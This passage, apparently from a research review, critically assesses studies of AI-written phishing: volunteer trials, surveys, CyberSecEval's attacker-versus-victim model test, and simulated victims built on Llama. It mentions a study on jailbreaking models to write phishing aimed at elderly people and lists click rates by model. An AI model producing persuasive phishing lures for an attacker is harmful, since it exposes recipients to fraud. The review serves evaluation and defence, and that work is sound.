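| Bethany and colleagues | Concurrent, same three topics | 3 AI, 3 human | One communications professional, edited by the researchers | GPT-4 | Ratio 1.11 (0.99 to 1.25) |
| Weinz and colleagues, survey against button email | Concurrent and random, different topic | 1 AI, 1 human at each company | The researchers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ratio from 0.53 to 10.0, depending on the company |
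| Sniegowski | Human-written generic emails | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Fine-tuned models | Often seemed more credible; no click rates in the summary |
| IBM, 2023 | Concurrent, different topic | 1 AI, 1 human | IBM's own specialists | ChatGPT | 11% against 14% |
| Hoxhunt, 2023 to 2025 | The company's own human-written lures | Changed between tests | Hoxhunt's own specialists | ChatGPT, later the company's own agent | Ratio 0.69, then 0.90, then 1.24 |

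## When real inboxes are ruled out: volunteers, surveys and simulated victims

A trial in real inboxes needs an organisation that lets researchers deceive its staff, and many researchers can't or don't want to find one. Instead, they can send lures to volunteers, ask people what they would do with a message, or have a language model play the recipient. In one volunteer study, AI-written emails and emails written by human experts both had a 54% click rate. That study is the likely source of the often repeated claim that 54% of people click on AI-written phishing but only 12% on human-written phishing.

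### 101 volunteers who expected marketing emails

Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. They told volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails and asked for each person's university and field of work. With a review board's approval, they did not disclose that the emails would imitate phishing or that clicks would be recorded. They then randomly assigned each person to one of four arms.

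| Arm | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 11.5% | 4% to 29% | The same for everyone |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 35% to 72% | The same for everyone, but aimed at people in universities |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 53.8% | 35% to 71% | Different for each person |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56.0% | 37% to 73% | Different for each person, with edits where the researchers wanted them |

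The paper gives a count only for the experts, so the other counts are the ones that fit its percentages. (Elsewhere it gives the AI arms as 25 and 26 people, the reverse of what the percentages require.)

AI alone beat the spam by 42 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 61, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the spam was a weak control. The researchers adapted it from a message in their own inboxes and expected fewer than 5% of people to click. It was also a single email, so the trial doesn't show that AI beats generic phishing by 42 points.

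Tailoring probably explains much of the gain. When the researchers asked people why they had trusted an email, about 40% of the answers in the AI arms mentioned personal relevance, compared with about 20% in the expert arm and none in the spam arm.

### Why the tie with the experts proves little

The trial was too small to show that AI equals human experts. Heiding and colleagues planned for a large effect and calculated that they needed 100 to 125 people. With 25 people per arm, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in click rate from 54% to 19%. Detecting a fall from 54% to 40% would take about 200 people per arm, and showing that two rates near 54% are within 10 points of each other would take about 520 per arm.

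The expert arm also tested only one email, an invitation to join a multidisciplinary research project. If expert emails vary as much as the ten lures Ho and colleagues studied at a hospital system, a typical one could have a click rate anywhere from about 11% to 92%.

A mistake in that email adds to the doubt. In 11 of the 24 copies, the link extended past the intended words to cover the rest of the message. Heiding and colleagues note that 8 of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with 54% of the whole expert arm, which includes the faulty copies. Of the 13 people who got the email as intended, 5 clicked (38%). A gap that large between faulty and correct copies would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the mistake may have had no effect. If it did raise clicks, the email the experts intended to send did worse than the AI's.

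The researchers were the experts who wrote the human email, and they also wrote the model's instructions. These instructions were more than 2,000 characters long, drew on the same persuasion guides as the expert email, and were tested extensively. Because both arms relied on expert skill, the trial provides little evidence about what a beginner could get from the same model.

The volunteers also made the system's work easier by giving their university and field, which helped it find the right person online even when the name was common. They had agreed to receive targeted emails, which may have made a personal message from a stranger seem less odd. AI-written spear phishing drew clicks from about 10% of recipients at Braunschweig, but the models there were also weaker, so the effect of volunteering is unknown.

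A preprint of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the true rates may be higher. Only 60 of the 101 people showed any activity, meaning that they clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, and the 44 who clicked were 73% of those 60. But everyone who clicked counts as active, while someone who read the email, distrusted it and forgot the gift card does not. The 73% therefore overstates the click rate among people who read the email, by an unknown amount.

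### What the profit estimate assumes

Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They count 30 minutes of work for every recipient of the expert email and 15 minutes for every recipient of the spam, which is why the experts seem to get only about one click per hour of work, compared with 32 for the AI.

But the experts wrote one email for all 24 people. If it took them 30 minutes, their 13 clicks come to 26 per hour, not far below the AI's 32. Counting the writing time only once helps spam even more. If 12% of people click, sending the same spam to 1,000 people would produce about 120 clicks from 15 minutes of writing.

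Heiding and colleagues reasonably expect the AI's advantage to return when recipients are too varied for one email to suit them all. An invitation that appeals to students and researchers would probably fail at a mixed company. Their trial did not test this because all the participants came from the same kind of place.

### How the spam became "human-written"

In its 2025 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft reported a 54% click-through rate for AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12% for "standard attempts". PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* repeats the comparison, but its headline contrasts the AI emails with "human ones". SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* adds that, according to the report, AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three figures match those in the 2024 preprint, so the volunteer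 study is probably their source.

"Standard attempts" is a vague but fair description of adapted spam. "Human" is misleading even if a person wrote the original spam, because the spam was the weaker of two human arms. Comparing the AI with the experts gives a ratio of 0.99 instead of 4.5. Even the ratio for the spam is very uncertain, since the exact counts give 4.7 with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 14.

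The misreading was still circulating in July 2026. Adaptive Security's *AI Phishing vs. Traditional Phishing* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells phishing simulations, gives 12% as the click rate for "traditional, human-crafted phishing". The same post cites the preprint as evidence that AI matches or exceeds human effectiveness, and it reports IBM's test, in which the human-written email did better. These claims don't fit together, and the post doesn't mention that the 12% came from spam.

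### An earlier study in which people were ahead

Some of the same researchers had run a similar study a year earlier, sending lures to 112 volunteers at a university (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023, *Devising and Detecting Phishing*). The emails in all four arms offered a gift card for the same coffee chain. The human-written email followed the V-Triad, a set of guidelines for writing deceptive messages that co-author Arun Vishwanath had developed.

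The paper gives each click rate as a range. The lower figure counts all volunteers, and the higher one leaves out those who neither clicked nor answered a later survey.

| Lure | All volunteers | Active volunteers only |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Human, using the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 with the guidelines did as well as the human-written email or better, but this is true only among the active volunteers. Among everyone assigned to those arms, it did 26 points worse. Counting all volunteers is safer because it preserves the random assignment.

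GPT-4 alone did much worse than the human-written email in both columns, but the writing wasn't the only difference. The human-written email had a logo and mentioned the students' university, while GPT-4's email didn't name the university. Every email had a footer saying it was part of a study. Only one student mentioned the footer afterwards, so most people may have missed it, as the researchers expected.

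The later paper uses the two studies to track how fast AI is improving. The click rate for emails written by AI alone rose from 30–44% to 54%, but AI matched humans partly because the rate for human-written emails fell from 69–79% to 54%. That drop probably reflects a change in the lure, from a free gift card to a research project, rather than a decline in the researchers' skill. Because the lure changed, the two studies can't show how much of AI's gain came from better models.

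The paper also reports that the share of AI-written emails the researchers would have left unchanged rose from 25% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. All the 2023 figures are multiples of 25%, as one would expect if the researchers had rated only four emails. The discussion then compares the 88% of profiles that were accurate in 2024 with the 25% for 2023, but the 25% measures the writing, and the paper gives no figure for profile accuracy that year. Models did improve between the two studies, but this comparison is too weak to measure by how much.

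### Older volunteers without a control

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written lures on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to join a study of behaviour around emails, and each received one to three lures. Twelve of them, or 11% (interval about 6% to 18%), clicked on a link, and the paper describes them as compromised.

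The 11% is a share of people, some of whom had three chances to click. The click rate per email sent is 4.5% (12 of 268). "Compromised" is also a strong word for a click that led straight to an explanation of the study, since nobody gave away a password or money.

The study had no human-written lures and no other control, so it can't show what AI added. It also can't show that older people are easier to deceive, because no younger group received the same emails. The 12% for spam from the 101-person study can't serve as a baseline either, because the volunteers, lures and number of emails all differed.

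In the paper's comparison of models, 91 emails by Meta's model drew 8 clicks (8.8%), 83 by Grok drew 3, 22 by Claude drew 1, and DeepSeek's 40 and GPT's 33 drew none. (These counts add up to 269 emails, one more than the total.) A true click rate of about 10% could still produce no clicks on 33 emails, so the results don't establish that Meta's model writes better lures than GPT. The models' emails also used different templates.

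Heiding and Lermen suggest that volunteers who know about a study and get several emails within days may be unusually careful. That is plausible, and it would make 4.5% an underestimate for real attacks, but it would not show whether a human-written email would have done better or worse.

### Asking people what they would do

Two studies at Brigham Young University in Utah avoided deceptive emails. In the text-message study by Francia and colleagues, 41 people supplied details about themselves and 25 came back for an interview. Each of the 25 received 12 printed messages written for them. There were four messages on each of three topics, two by GPT-4 and two by students. Participants did not know at first that the messages imitated phishing. They ranked the messages from most to least likely to make them click, then marked the point above which they would intend to click.

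This method compares how each person responds to both kinds of message, so a trusting participant affects both equally. That helps a small study, but 25 people were still too few to show whether GPT-4 or the students did better. About 100 people would have halved the width of the interval for the difference.

Topic had a clearer effect. People intended to click on 38% of the messages about their job, 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about something they had posted online. Adjusting for topic and length reduced the odds ratio for GPT-4 from 1.43 to 1.16.

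The rankings can't show whether any of the messages were good. GPT-4's messages had an average rank of 6.41 and the students' 6.59, but ranks from 1 to 12 always average 6.5, however good or bad the messages are. Only the marker for intended clicks gives any indication of how convincing a message was on its own.

*Engineered Persuasion* tested whether more personal detail makes an AI-written email more convincing. The researchers recruited 180 American workers online and had them enter facts about their jobs. GPT-4o used these facts to write eight emails for each person, at four levels of detail. The lowest level included only the workplace, and the highest added the person's name, job title and duties, a coworker and a shared project. The workers knew that the emails were AI-written imitations of phishing. For each one, they chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the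 email or report it.

Across 1,436 ratings, participants chose to open the link 36.9% of the time. That share rose from 31.9% at the lowest level of personal detail to 43.0% at the highest. Decisions to report the email fell from 37% to 28% of the remaining responses, so personal detail may also reduce the warnings that a security team receives. Details helped when they fitted the person's work, but several people distrusted emails that got their duties wrong or mentioned a team that didn't exist.

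At Braunschweig, by contrast, people with long profiles clicked less on AI-written spear phishing. The survey is better evidence of whether detail makes an email seem more convincing, because each person saw all four levels of detail and had supplied the facts. But it included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI writes better lures than people do.

Neither study measures clicks. A click in a real inbox depends on whether someone opens the message and how closely they read it while busy with something else. In these studies, everyone read every message because the researchers asked them to. Saying "I would click" carried no risk, and the survey didn't let people choose to ignore an email, though people probably ignore most phishing emails.

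Survey answers from people who know that they are looking at phishing aren't necessarily a lower limit on real clicks, though one might expect such people to be too cautious. The survey's 36.9% is more than three times the click rate for AI-written spear phishing in the inboxes at Braunschweig. The people, emails and models all differed, so the gap doesn't measure the survey's error.

*AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, a report by the Utah news site KSL, describes the university's research as showing that people are more likely to fall for AI-written scams than human-written ones. Neither study supports that, because nobody in either one actually fell for a scam. The text-message study also found no reliable difference between AI-written and human-written messages, and the survey included no human-written messages for comparison.

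### Letting a model judge the lures or play the victim

Replacing the recipient with a language model removes the need for volunteers. An early example is the spear-phishing test in CyberSecEval 3, a collection of security tests for language models that Meta published in 2024. One model plays the attacker in a conversation, a second plays the victim, and a third grades the attempt. Such a test is quick to repeat when a new model comes out. Its score measures the third model's judgment of how well the first persuaded the second.

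In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025) simulate phishing with Meta's Llama 3.1, and the simulated victim provides the score. It reads a social media message, reasons about it and rates how likely it would be to follow the link, from 1 to 10. The researchers can vary the victim's knowledge of phishing and see how the ratings change. The simulation then keeps or combines the attacker's most successful strategies and repeats the process over many rounds.

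Using Llama as a simulated victim allows far more comparisons than any staff council would accept. But the ratings are not probabilities, so a rise from 4 to 8 does not mean twice as many clicks. Selecting strategies by these ratings over many rounds also favors those that best suit the simulated victim, including any quirks it doesn't share with people. A rising score could therefore mean that the attacker has become more persuasive or that it has adapted to Llama's quirks.

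Sato and colleagues cite psychological research in which language models reproduced human behaviour in social situations to support their approach. This research makes a simulated victim worth trying, but it isn't evidence that the ratings predict clicks on phishing.

Heiding and colleagues provide a rough test of model judges, though they designed it to study defences. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the suspiciousness of emails from 0 to 100, and counted a rating of at least 50 as a detection. The table treats each model as a simulated victim who clicks on every email rated below 50, and compares these predicted clicks with what the volunteers did.

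| Emails | GPT-4o would click | Claude would click | Volunteers who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, from the trial | 85% | 0% | 55% |
| Human experts' | 45% | 0% | 54% |
| Ordinary phishing | 31% | 19% | 12% |

Only the top row uses the same emails for models and people. The models rated nine expert emails and 53 ordinary phishing emails, while the volunteers in those arms received one email of each type. The top row is still enough to show the difficulty, since 28 of the 51 people who received an AI-written email clicked, while one model would have clicked on nearly all of these emails and the other on none.

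GPT-4o rated the AI-written emails less suspicious than ordinary phishing, which matches the volunteers' behaviour, but Claude rated them more suspicious. Claude was too good at detecting phishing to stand in for people who often miss it. A researcher who used it as a simulated victim would have concluded that AI made phishing less successful.

Raising or lowering the threshold of 50 could bring either model closer to the real click rate, but choosing the right one requires data on real clicks. The wording of the question matters too. In an earlier test on 20 emails, models detected more phishing when researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked about its intention, and people reading email at work are asked neither question.

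### How to check a substitute against real clicks

Researchers can validate a survey or a model judge by testing it on lures whose click rates are already known. The Phishing Email Suspicion Test, which *Engineered Persuasion* cites, compares people's suspicion ratings in a laboratory with the results of emails in the field, and treats them as separate measures. Researchers could make the same comparison for a simulated victim by having it rate lures from past campaigns and calculating how closely the ranking by rating matches the ranking by click rate.

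The number of lures limits what such a check can show. With the ten lures from the hospital system, a rank correlation below about 0.65 would be compatible with no relationship. With the 31 templates that Tóth and colleagues used, that threshold falls to about 0.36. The check should also use lures whose results the model can't have seen in its training data.

To measure uplift, a judge has to make the same errors on AI-written lures as on human-written ones, so accurate predictions for human-written lures are not enough. Suppose both kinds have a true click rate of 10%, but a bias toward the model's style leads the judge to rate the AI-written lures one percentage point higher. A test with 10,000 simulated victims would then show a precise but false advantage for AI. Adding more simulated victims would narrow the confidence interval without removing the error, so researchers need to check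 the judge against real clicks on both kinds of lure.

| Substitute | Can replace a field trial for | Cannot replace it for |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who don't expect phishing | Finding large differences between lures and learning why people clicked | Click rates among people who never signed up, or small differences unless the trial is large |
| Ranking messages in an interview | Comparing topics and writers for the same person | Any click rate |
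| Disclosed survey | Testing which details make a message convincing or suspicious | The effect of inattention, or the share of people who would click |
| Model judge | Sorting many lures before a trial | Measuring uplift, unless its scores predict clicks on both human and AI lures |
| Simulated victim | Exploring many strategies, or repeating one test on each new model | Showing that a higher score means more people deceived |

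These methods can also improve a field trial. In the design with 80 writers, for example, a model judge could replace the panel that scores the unaided lures, even if its scores were poor. The pairs of writers would be less well matched and the result less precise, but the trial would still assign the model at random and measure clicks by real recipients.
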